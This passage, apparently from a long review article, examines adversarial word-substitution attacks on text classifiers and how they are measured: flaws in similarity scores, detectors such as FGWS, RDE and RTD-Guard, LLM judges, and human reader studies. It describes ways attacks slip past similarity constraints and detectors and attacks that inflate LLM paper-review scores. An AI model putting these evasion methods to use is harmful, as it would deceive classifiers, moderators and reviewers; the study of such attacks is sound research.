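|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.995 |
| 215 | 0.99996 |

The two words have nothing in common by this measure, but swapping one for the other in a 215-word film review barely changes the similarity score. Real encoders do more than add up words, and some words count more than others, but Morris points out that a single swap still tends to affect their scores less as the text gets longer.

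TextFooler reduces this effect by comparing only a window of 15 words around each replacement. In the simplified encoder, the swap would then score 0.991 in any text longer than 15 words, which is still high enough to pass any usual minimum.

Newer encoders have not solved the problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta, on a 44-word sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences as well raises the similarity to 0.98.

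*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examines how several widely used encoders, including the GTE, BGE and E5 families, handle negation poorly. In one example, people rated the similarity between the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine encoders gave a negated version of the headline a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One GTE model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

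Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs. The encoders scored the first sentence as more similar to its own negation than to the other sentence in 52% of pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% of pairs rated above 0.8. Cao attributes this to the encoders giving more weight to topic and sentence structure than to negation. That suits a search engine, since someone looking for texts about white horses may also want one that denies a horse is white. But it makes the scores unreliable for checking whether an attack has kept the meaning.

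However, the vectors do contain information about negation. Cao gave more weight to the numbers that best separate paraphrases from negations, which significantly improved the scores without changing the encoder.

### BERTScore, perplexity and grammar errors

BERTScore uses BERT to give each word a vector that depends on its sentence. It matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities. If seven words in an eight-word review match at 0.98 and the replaced one matches at 0.70, the average is 0.945. In a 200-word text with one such replacement, it would be 0.979, so here too a bad replacement lowers the score less in a longer text. Antonyms can also score as close matches, as they can with older word vectors.

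Perplexity needs only the altered text. A language model reads it from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For N words, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely words. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text. If an attack replaces one word with another that is 100 times less likely and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the perplexity rises by 78% in an eight-word sentence but only 2% in a 200-word review.

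Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* that attacks often use perplexity as a constraint to keep the text fluent. This constraint does not preserve meaning, since an antonym is often as easy to predict as the original word. Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of how suspicious a text looks, as the scores of ROCKET's repetitive tweets showed.

Grammar checkers count errors directly, and researchers subtract the number in the original text to find how many the attack added. The accuracy of this count depends on the checker. LanguageTool missed most of the wrong verb forms that Chiang and Lee inserted, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that its results differ from readers' judgments.

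### The same score as constraint and as grade

A similarity score can be used to constrain the attack or to grade the finished texts. If researchers use the same score for both, the result makes the attack look better than it is. If an attack discards every text that scores below 0.9, the remaining texts will have an average similarity of at least 0.9, even if each one replaces a word with its antonym.

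Choosing the highest-scoring text adds a second bias. Suppose an attack finds five versions that fool the classifier, and careful readers would give each of them a similarity of 0.80. The encoder makes small errors and scores the versions 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. These scores average 0.80, but the attack returns the last version and reports 0.85. The extra 0.05 is encoder error, and an attack that tries more versions is likely to find a larger error.

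Grading with a different measure removes much of this bias, unless both measures have the same weakness. Two encoders that are insensitive to negation would both give a high similarity score to a text that adds "not" to the original.

### Six attacks at matched levels of success

Attacks are also hard to compare when their success rates differ, because a weak attack can preserve the quality of a text by changing little of it. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned six attacks to reach similar classifier accuracies before comparing the altered texts. On Yelp reviews, they aimed to lower the classifier's accuracy to about 90%, 80% and 70%. On short film reviews, where the classifier was initially less accurate, the targets were 60%, 50% and 30%.

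The attacks targeted a CNN and two Bi-LSTMs, one of which learned to focus on important words. All three were sentiment classifiers from before BERT. TextFooler was the only black-box attack, and the other five were white-box. FGM, FGVM and DeepFool shift the word vectors in a direction that should cause an error, then replace each shifted vector with the nearest real word. TYC finds replacements in a similar way but inserts them one at a time. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which single replacement will increase the classifier's error most.

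Xu and colleagues measured BLEU, sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and fluency. For fluency, they first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated jumbled words as very acceptable. They replaced it with a score based on XLNet, another language model:

ln P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

P(s) is the probability of the text s, and |s| is its length. Dividing by |s| keeps long texts from scoring badly just because they contain more words. Subtracting the original's score measures how much less fluent the attack made the text.

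The table gives results for Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and the Bi-LSTM that focused on important words, which had an accuracy of 96.8% before the attacks. Each cell gives the value at the mildest setting reached, then at the strongest of the three levels. BLEU and similarity are multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 93.0%; 72.7% | 34.6; 2.7 | 17.4; below 0 |
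| FGVM | 93.4%; 77.8% | 29.1; 4.6 | 10.1; below 0 |
| DeepFool | 94.7%; 72.1% | 20.1; 3.1 | above 60; below 0 |
| TYC | 91.7%; 75.3% | 64.7; 41.2 | about 39; below 0 |
| HotFlip | 92.5%; 75.3% | 92.6; 80.0 | 66.5; 38.1 |
| TextFooler | 86.5%; 73.6% | 92.6; 88.5 | 88.7; 84.1 |

Both scores fell for every attack as it became stronger. They fell furthest for FGM, FGVM and DeepFool, which mostly produced jumbled words. TextFooler did best, but it was the only one of the six attacks that required a minimum sentence similarity, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

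HotFlip scored higher on Yelp reviews of up to 200 words, with a similarity of 62.9 instead of 38.1 at a similar accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer review gives the attack more weak spots to choose from. But part of the gain may come from the encoder, since the same bad replacement lowers similarity less in a longer text.

To check the measures, Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge texts altered by TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler. They used 50 texts for each attack and level of success, half originally positive and half negative. The workers judged whether each text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They saw the original only for the paraphrase question. They also rated the naturalness and sentiment of 50 unaltered texts as a baseline.

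Sentence similarity generally matched the workers' judgments of meaning, and the XLNet score matched their judgments of fluency. BLEU was less reliable, since HotFlip's texts scored high on the short Yelp reviews although the workers rated them as poor paraphrases. Only TextFooler's texts were good paraphrases on that dataset, so its lead in similarity was not only due to its similarity constraint. At the strongest level, the workers found TextFooler's texts slightly more natural than the unaltered reviews.

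The workers also found that all three attacks had changed the original sentiment to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues call this cheating, because the measured success rate then includes texts that reveal no weakness in the classifier.

The loss of sentiment did not grow steadily with attack success. For HotFlip and TextFooler, agreement with the original label was higher at the strongest level than at the mildest. With 50 texts in each group, random variation can shift a percentage by up to 14 points in either direction, so this rise may be due to chance. The experiment covers only sentiment and very old classifiers, but its method of comparing attacks at equal success also applies to newer classifiers.

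### Attacking the similarity model itself

Morris calls an altered text a second-order adversarial example if it changes the meaning but the similarity model accepts it, as with "Two women are standing down", because it fools the model that enforces the constraint. A first-order example fools the classifier and keeps the meaning.

To test how easily similarity models make such errors, Morris attacked two of them, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore. The attack replaces three words in a text with antonyms from WordNet and succeeds if the similarity stays above the minimum. It uses a language model, GPT-2, to exclude any antonym that is much less likely in context than the original word. For comparison, Morris ran an ordinary attack on nine classifiers, with WordNet synonyms as replacements and the same similarity models as constraints.

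In one film review, the antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the altered review a similarity of 0.92 to the original. An ordinary attack on the same review changed "however" to "still" and "disgust" to "horror" and scored 0.96, so a minimum similarity of 0.9 would accept both versions.

Morris repeated the attacks with many different minimum scores, because a score of 0.8 from one model may correspond to 0.5 from the other. Each minimum gives two success rates, one for the ordinary attack and one for the antonym attack. Morris plotted the first against the second and divided the area under the curve by the product of the highest values the two rates reached. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A result of 1 would mean the constraint can let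 through every successful ordinary attack before it accepts any antonyms.

The table gives the range over three classifiers for each dataset, with 100 texts per attack.

| Dataset | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.57–0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| SST-2 | 0.29–0.41 | 0.42–0.51 |
| MR | 0.38–0.45 | 0.38–0.47 |

The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, though in one only by 0.383 to 0.382. Morris concludes that the encoder is an effective constraint and that BERTScore is nearly useless, but admits that neither scored especially well. Morris takes the antonym attack's lower success rate as a sign that most successful attacks in the literature are real errors by the classifier.

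A second test favoured BERTScore. Morris replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms and measured how well each model distinguished the synonym substitutions from the antonym ones. BERTScore scored 0.71 and the Universal Sentence Encoder 0.64 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). BERTScore also did better, with 0.66 against 0.61, on a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Morris suspects that BERTScore is better when only one or two words change and worse when more do.

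Both experiments assume that WordNet synonyms keep the meaning and that antonyms destroy it. Chiang and Lee later found that most of the WordNet replacements they examined had the wrong sense, which undermines the first assumption. Antonyms can also cancel each other out, since a film that may displease people who hate pop songs is not so different from one that may please people who love them. The results are therefore good evidence that similarity models accept some reversals, but weak evidence about how many published successes are genuine.

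### Programs that flag altered texts

A detector is a program designed to recognise altered texts without access to the originals. Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag every text whose score passes a limit. Researchers usually set that limit so that the detector wrongly flags about 10% of normal texts, then report the share of altered texts it flags.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In IMDB reviews, the words that the PWWS attack replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times. The paper's detector, FGWS, replaces each rare word with its most common synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its label drops sharply.

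In one review, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative. FGWS turned "impertinent" back into "smart" and "odoriferous" into "sweet", and the label returned to positive. FGWS caught 76% to 92% of altered IMDB reviews and 57% to 75% of altered SST-2 sentences across four kinds of attack on RoBERTa. Attackers can avoid rare words, but the attacks became much weaker when Mozes and colleagues restricted them to equally common words, because they had fewer candidates.

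*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes another kind of detector, called RDE, which uses the vector that a classifier such as BERT computes just before it chooses a label. Vectors of normal texts form a dense cloud for each class. RDE estimates the shape of each cloud from the training data, after compressing the vectors to 100 dimensions and ignoring outliers. It flags a text whose vector lies where normal texts are rare. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so their texts often end up in the sparse region between two clouds.

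A newer detector, *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses ELECTRA, a model Google trained to recognise which words in a text another model had replaced. The detector hides the five most suspicious words and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes sharply. It needs only two queries to the classifier and no examples of attacks.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detectors on BERT. Each cell in the table shows the share of altered texts caught, first for TextFooler and then for TFAdjusted. TFAdjusted is a version of TextFooler that raises the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences to make its changes less noticeable.

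| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5%; 31.4% | 43.9%; 24.6% | 39.8%; 13.9% |
| FGWS (rare words) | 82.4%; 64.1% | 84.6%; 72.6% | 84.7%; 79.7% |
| RDE (density) | 95.8%; 92.2% | 96.6%; 98.7% | 95.8%; 92.1% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5%; 100% | 98.5%; 96.3% | 99.1%; 100% |

Stricter limits made the altered texts much harder to detect with perplexity and somewhat harder with word frequency, but gave no consistent protection against RDE or RTD-Guard. RDE looks for unusual internal vectors in the classifier rather than odd words, so it can flag even a sentence that reads well. According to *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), FGWS is designed only for changes to whole words, whereas WDR, which measures how the classifier reacts when each word is deleted, can also handle misspellings.

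RDE works less well on short texts. With BERT as the target, it detected only 48% to 66% of altered SST-2 sentences, depending on the attack. The 2026 comparison did not include such short texts.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Yoo, Jang and colleagues let an attack continue after the label changed, until the text lay deeper in the wrong class. This made RDE, a detector that looks inside the classifier, less accurate, but detection by perplexity and word frequency improved because the attack changed more words. An attacker with full access to the classifier could evade RDE altogether, but the texts had more grammar errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, which made the changes easier for people to see.

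A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 of every 10,000 incoming texts were altered, a detector that caught 98 of them would also flag 990 normal texts, so only about one flagged text in 11 would be an attack. Gupta and colleagues instead use a program that rewrites every text before it reaches the classifier, to undo any attack and leave normal texts unchanged. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under attack by over four percentage points compared with the best earlier defence and lowered accuracy on normal texts by only 0.5 points.

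### Language models as judges

Large language models can follow instructions such as "decide whether these two texts mean the same thing", so researchers have begun to use them instead of similarity scores. For example, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the texts produced by their attack and by competing attacks.

The best evidence that such judges agree with people comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The study's attacks alter a language model's input to make the model produce unsupported statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the altered input was still equivalent to the original, and two people applied the same criteria to 150 examples.

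The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 84% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. The language model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the attacks targeted language models, so the result may not carry over to word-swap attacks on classifiers.

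Weaker judge models can rate flawed text too highly. *YESciEval* (2025) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as a judge of answers to scientific questions. Its ratings of normal answers generally matched human judgment. But when the researchers broke the grammar, whether subtly or extremely, the model still gave the answers high scores and occasionally used criteria it had not been given. A judge with this fault would approve many of the texts that already pass a similarity check.

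The criteria for judging rewrites matter as much as the model that scores them. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests 36 ways of rewriting texts to mislead programs that detect machine-written text. GPT-4o rated each method's rewrites between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, and BERTScore ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Three people checked 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. Being fluent and on topic is a much lower standard than preserving meaning, since "The food was bad" is fluent and stays on the topic of "The food was good" but means the opposite.

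## What tests with human readers show

Automatic measures only estimate how readers will perceive a text, so some researchers ask readers directly. The results depend heavily on what readers are asked and what they already know.

### Four questions for readers

The altered review "The plot drags, yet the performing is terrific" shows how the usual tests work. Researchers can ask readers to label it as positive or negative. Most would call it positive, which makes it valid. Researchers can also ask whether a person wrote the text or a computer altered it, and "the performing" would make many readers suspicious. Or they can ask readers to mark the words they think a computer changed. Someone who marks "performing" but not "terrific" has found one of the two altered words, or 50%. To test whether the meaning survived, researchers also show readers the original and ask them to rate how similar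 the two are in meaning, often on a scale from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

Readers' answers need to be compared with a baseline. With two possible labels, readers who guess are right half the time. Readers also suspect some genuine texts, so the suspicion rate for altered texts means little without the rate for originals. When readers are asked to mark altered words and an attack changed five words out of 20, a reader who marks five at random will find a quarter of the altered words on average.

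Asking readers whether a computer altered a text tells them to expect alterations. They then look for odd words that they would otherwise skip or blame on a careless writer, so such a test probably overstates how suspicious ordinary readers would be.

### Small tests by the authors of attacks

Most early evidence came from researchers who tested their own attacks on a few readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that three had used no readers. The TextFooler paper used two readers, the papers on BAE, BERT-Attack and the HowNet attack of Zang and colleagues used three each, and the PWWS paper used six. Most of the 16 papers asked readers to label the text. Only four asked whether the text looked suspicious, two asked whether it kept its meaning, and one asked which words had changed.

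*TextBugger* (2018) tested by far the most readers and was the only study to ask them about individual words. On a crowdsourcing site, 297 people gave 3,177 valid answers about 500 original and 500 altered texts, taken from film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They labelled each text and marked any words that seemed suspicious or inappropriate. They gave the right label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, and most of their mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts.

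The readers found 30.1% of the errors the attack added and 38.0% of those the original writers made. Inserted characters were the easiest to find, and substituted words the hardest. Among the look-alike characters, readers often noticed a zero in place of the letter "o".

These results are good evidence that TextBugger's changes rarely affect the label readers give a text. They are weaker evidence about suspicion, because nobody asked the readers whether a text as a whole looked as if a computer had altered it. A single strange word can make a reader suspect a text, even if the reader misses the other changes. The readers also didn't compare the original and altered versions, so a text could have kept its label but lost much of its meaning.

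Small tests are still common. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label 50 altered texts from each of five label-only attacks on BERT. The volunteers labeled 62.8% to 70.4% of the short MR sentences correctly, depending on the attack, and 64.4% to 90.6% of the much longer IMDB reviews. Guo and colleagues' own attack had the highest accuracy on both datasets, but its lead on MR was only 2.9 points, or one or two texts in 50. Even for this attack, about three in ten labels on MR were wrong. Without the volunteers' accuracy on the original texts, it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

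*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) used three students to judge an attack on models that classify linked documents. The students saw the sentences in random order, without knowing which attack had produced them, and rated the language from 1 to 5. This is a fair way to compare fluency, but a sentence that means the opposite of the original can still be rated 5.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

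Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much broader test, using nine word-replacement attacks, all with default settings, against DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp. The attacks produced 25,283 altered texts that fooled the classifiers, and the survey used about 3,000 of them. No text was longer than 50 words.

Of the 378 readers, 178 came through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through a paid crowdsourcing site. English was a native or equally strong language for 136 of them, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency. The survey began by explaining that a program may have altered some texts by replacing words, but it gave no hint about how the program chose the replacements. It then had three parts:

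1. Readers saw five original and five altered texts, one at a time and in mixed order. They labelled each text, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer then marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. Readers saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and had to mark exactly that many.
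3. Readers saw the same four texts beside their originals and judged whether the attack had added grammar errors and whether the meaning had survived.

In the table, clarity and meaning are average ratings from 1 to 4. FGA and IGA are attacks that improve a text over many generations, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its paper's first author.

| Attack | Right label | Suspected | Altered words found, number unknown | Altered words found, number known | Clarity | Meaning kept |
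|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| Zang and colleagues | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
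| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% | 45.28% | 52.38% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | – | – | 3.44 | – |

Readers mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. A few attacks caused most of this increase. Readers' accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler, FGA, IGA and Kuleshov was not significantly lower than on the originals, but on texts altered by BAE and CLARE it was barely better than guessing.

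BAE and CLARE both take their replacements from a masked language model. Readers found CLARE's texts clearer than those of any other attack except FGA, and they were less suspicious of texts from BAE and CLARE than of those from most other attacks. But they gave both the lowest ratings for keeping the meaning. Texts from these attacks typically seem to read fairly well but change the original meaning, which is the usual fault of replacements from a masked language model.

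The results were different for BERT-Attack, which also uses a language model. Readers suspected 63.9% of its texts but identified only 30.3% of the altered words in them.

Readers marked words only in texts they already suspected, so the 45.28% detection rate for altered words covers only those texts. If the texts they trusted had about as many altered words, readers found only about 27% of all altered words without help (0.6033 × 0.4528). That is close to TextBugger's 30.1%, although TextBugger mostly edits characters.

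Readers who knew how many words had been altered found 52.38% of them. This figure covers all the texts in the second part of the survey, including any that a reader would not have suspected. According to the published counts of answers, the attacks had changed 20% to 25% of the words in these texts on average. Readers who marked words at random would have found about the same share of the changes, so the actual readers did at least twice as well as chance.

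### Grammar, clarity and the number of changes

Readers who saw both the original and altered versions said the attack had added grammar errors to 40.6% of the altered texts. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Native speakers saw added errors in 45.0% of the texts, while readers with limited proficiency saw them in 31.7%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammar errors do not make readers more suspicious, and the later blog post *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* repeats that small errors matter little if the meaning is clear. This finding may come from misreading the answers. Readers were asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that they saw no errors, but Dyrmishi and colleagues treat it as a report of errors.

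Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts for which the answer to the grammar question was "yes" and 73.0% of those for which it was "no". If "yes" means correct grammar, readers were more suspicious of texts they thought had errors, as one would expect. Reading "yes" this way would also explain two other odd results. The paper says that readers reported fewer errors in texts with more changes, whereas LanguageTool found more. It also says that CLARE's texts contained errors most often of all the attacks but had the fewest added errors, and that the reverse was true of BERT-Attack's.

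The link between clarity and suspicion is much firmer. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found unclear, 75.7% of the barely clear ones, 56.7% of the almost clear ones and 25.5% of the very clear ones. The last figure is close to the 21.43% for originals, so a very clear altered text raises little more suspicion than a genuine one, although its meaning may have changed.

Texts with a higher modification rate were more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. The rate had no significant effect on whether readers chose the right label or on the share of altered words they found. One badly chosen word can thus reverse the label, and further changes mainly make the text look stranger.

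Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to spread the texts evenly over modification rates from 0% to 40%, which affects their headline figures. More than a quarter of the readers' judgments about suspicion were of texts in the top band, with 35% to 40% of the words changed. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler in 2019, the average share of words changed was at most 17% on each of the same three datasets. Readers would probably suspect fewer than 60% of the altered texts if the sample matched what the attacks usually produce.

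The uneven rates also complicate comparisons between attacks. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which may partly explain why FGA aroused the least suspicion. The figure for FGA is also based on only about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only word replacements and sentiment classification, and only in informal English reviews of films and businesses. Readers might react differently to longer texts, and a grammar error might stand out more in formal ones.

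### How much a reader's suspicion is worth

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical in real-world situations involving people. Two calculations not in the paper help to judge this claim.

The first measures how well readers tell altered texts from originals. A reader who suspects everything would catch every altered text, so the measure has to count false alarms as well. Psychologists use a number called d′ (d-prime):

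d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here the hit rate is 60.33% and the false-alarm rate is 21.43%:

d′ = 0.26 − (−0.79) = 1.05

A d′ of 0 would mean that readers cannot tell altered text from original text. Under the usual assumptions, a reader with a d′ of 1.05 who saw one text of each kind would pick the altered one about 77% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. For individual attacks, d′ ranges from about 0.70 for FGA to 1.27 for the attack of Zang and colleagues.

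The second calculation asks how often a suspicious reader is right. In the survey, about half of the texts were altered, but in an ordinary inbox or comment section the share would be much lower. Suppose that it is 1 in 100 and that a moderator reads 10,000 texts with the same hit and false-alarm rates:

| | Texts | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 60 |
| Genuine | 9,900 | 2,122 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,182 |

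Only 60 of the 2,182 suspected texts are altered, so the moderator's suspicion is right about 2.8% of the time. In the survey, where half the texts were altered, it would be right about 74% of the time. A moderator who removed every suspected text would delete about 35 genuine ones for each altered one.

Moderators would soon notice this and become more cautious about flagging texts. If they wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine texts and kept the same d′, they would catch only about 10% of the altered ones, and roughly nine in ten of the texts they flagged would still be genuine. People therefore cannot reliably filter out rare adversarial texts by odd wording alone.

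The claim that attacks are impractical is stronger when the reader is the target. Recipients of a phishing email can ignore it on a vague suspicion and lose little if they are wrong. But readers still trusted 39.67% of the altered reviews, compared with 78.57% of the originals. If the same rates held for phishing emails, altering a message would roughly halve the number of people who trust it. A criminal who sends thousands of emails might accept that loss if the unaltered version would never get past the filter.

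An adversarial text that has lost its original meaning is invalid, however rare such texts are. Loss of meaning is a serious objection to BAE and CLARE but a weak one to TextFooler, whose texts got the right label almost as often as the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues take a milder position at the end of their paper, saying that the right criteria depend on the situation and that they don't mean to call any attack worse than its authors claimed.

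### Replacements chosen by people

If machines produce odd texts because they choose words badly, people might do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, where 43 crowd workers tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. The screen highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output and showed its new confidence after each attempt. The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews in a practice round, where they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve both. Language technology researchers did worse than that.

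Mozes and colleagues then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews. A separate group of readers rated the sentiment and naturalness of every version from 1 to 5, and three or four readers rated each text on each question. In the table, the last two columns cover only texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment. The loss of naturalness is the drop in the average rating from the original to the altered version, so a negative number means readers found the altered version more natural.

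| Attacker | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| Zang and colleagues | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People did not write better adversarial texts than the machines. Only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment, the lowest share of the five sources, compared with 90% of their unsuccessful texts. None of the differences in naturalness between people and machines was statistically significant. With so few attempts, many workers may have fooled the classifier in the most obvious way, by making a negative review less negative.

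The workers' great advantage was that they needed only about 11 queries per success, but this count leaves out the queries used to highlight words for them. The classifier had to score the review once for each word, which adds about 215 queries for an IMDB review of average length. With these included, people still needed far fewer queries than the genetic algorithm, but not many fewer than BAE.

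One of the reviews shows why attacks can score better on long texts in this kind of test. In the original, the writer wonders how big stars can appear in "one of the dullest movies" they have ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which sounds like praise, yet readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. Text length may also explain why BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of these reviews, but readers gave the right label to only 55.4% of BAE's texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where no text had more than 50 words.

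In a later experiment, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, people and Llama 3.3 rewrote whole statements to fool a lie detector. To test whether the rewrites kept the original story, the experiment had 349 readers rate how realistically each rewritten statement followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Readers also rated the original statements against these summaries for comparison. Using summaries avoided encouraging readers to compare the wording of the two versions.

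Llama's rewrites followed from the summaries about as well as the originals did, but people's rewrites did not follow as well. The researchers therefore dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, almost a quarter of them, before comparing success rates. In the remaining rewrites, people made 52.7% of lies pass as true and 52.2% of true statements pass as lies. Llama's rates were 90.6% and 4.2%, respectively. According to the paper, the 2021 study showed that people's changes remained valid more often than a machine's, but the sentiment ratings in that study show the reverse.

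### Finding changes in a scientific paper

The longest texts in these reader tests come from *Breaking the Reviewer*, which studies attacks meant to raise the scores that language models give scientific papers. The readers were master's and doctoral students who knew the subject. They first saw an altered and an unaltered paper and had to pick the altered one or say they couldn't tell. They then saw one altered paper, were told which kind of attack had changed it, and had to mark the paragraph that showed the attack most clearly.

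The published accuracy leaves out readers who said they couldn't tell. The study had 31 participants, but the percentages fit 29 answers per attack, so the counts in the table are based on 29. PuncAttack inserts punctuation into words, as in "c&onjunction", and StyleAdv rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible.

| Attack | Couldn't tell which paper | Picked the altered paper | Marked the right paragraph |
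|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 16 of 29 | 8 of 13 (62%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 12 of 29 | 15 of 17 (88%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| TextFooler (words) | 13 of 29 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 21 of 29 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| StyleAdv (style) | 7 of 29 | 16 of 22 (73%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |

In DeepWordBug, most readers who weren't told what to look for couldn't say which paper contained misspellings. Once they knew that the attack misspells words, nearly all who marked a paragraph chose the right one. Knowing the method helped much less with replaced words, because any word in the paper could be a replacement and most look normal.

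The groups are small, and the 50% for BERT-Attack comes from only eight people, but the difference between 24 of 25 and 2 of 26 is far too large to be due to chance. It also fits the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where readers found fewer of BERT-Attack's altered words than of any other attack's when they didn't know how many there were.

The students did not judge whether the altered papers kept their meaning. The paper describes BERT-Attack's changes as preserving meaning, but in the printed example the attack reversed it by changing "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". A reader without the original has no reason to question "explicit", so an attack can go unnoticed even when it misstates what the scientists did.

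### Readers and text from language models

The tests of word replacement provide little evidence about attacks in which a language model rewrites the whole text. Two studies from 2026 suggest that readers would find such rewrites harder to detect, although neither used texts designed to fool a classifier.

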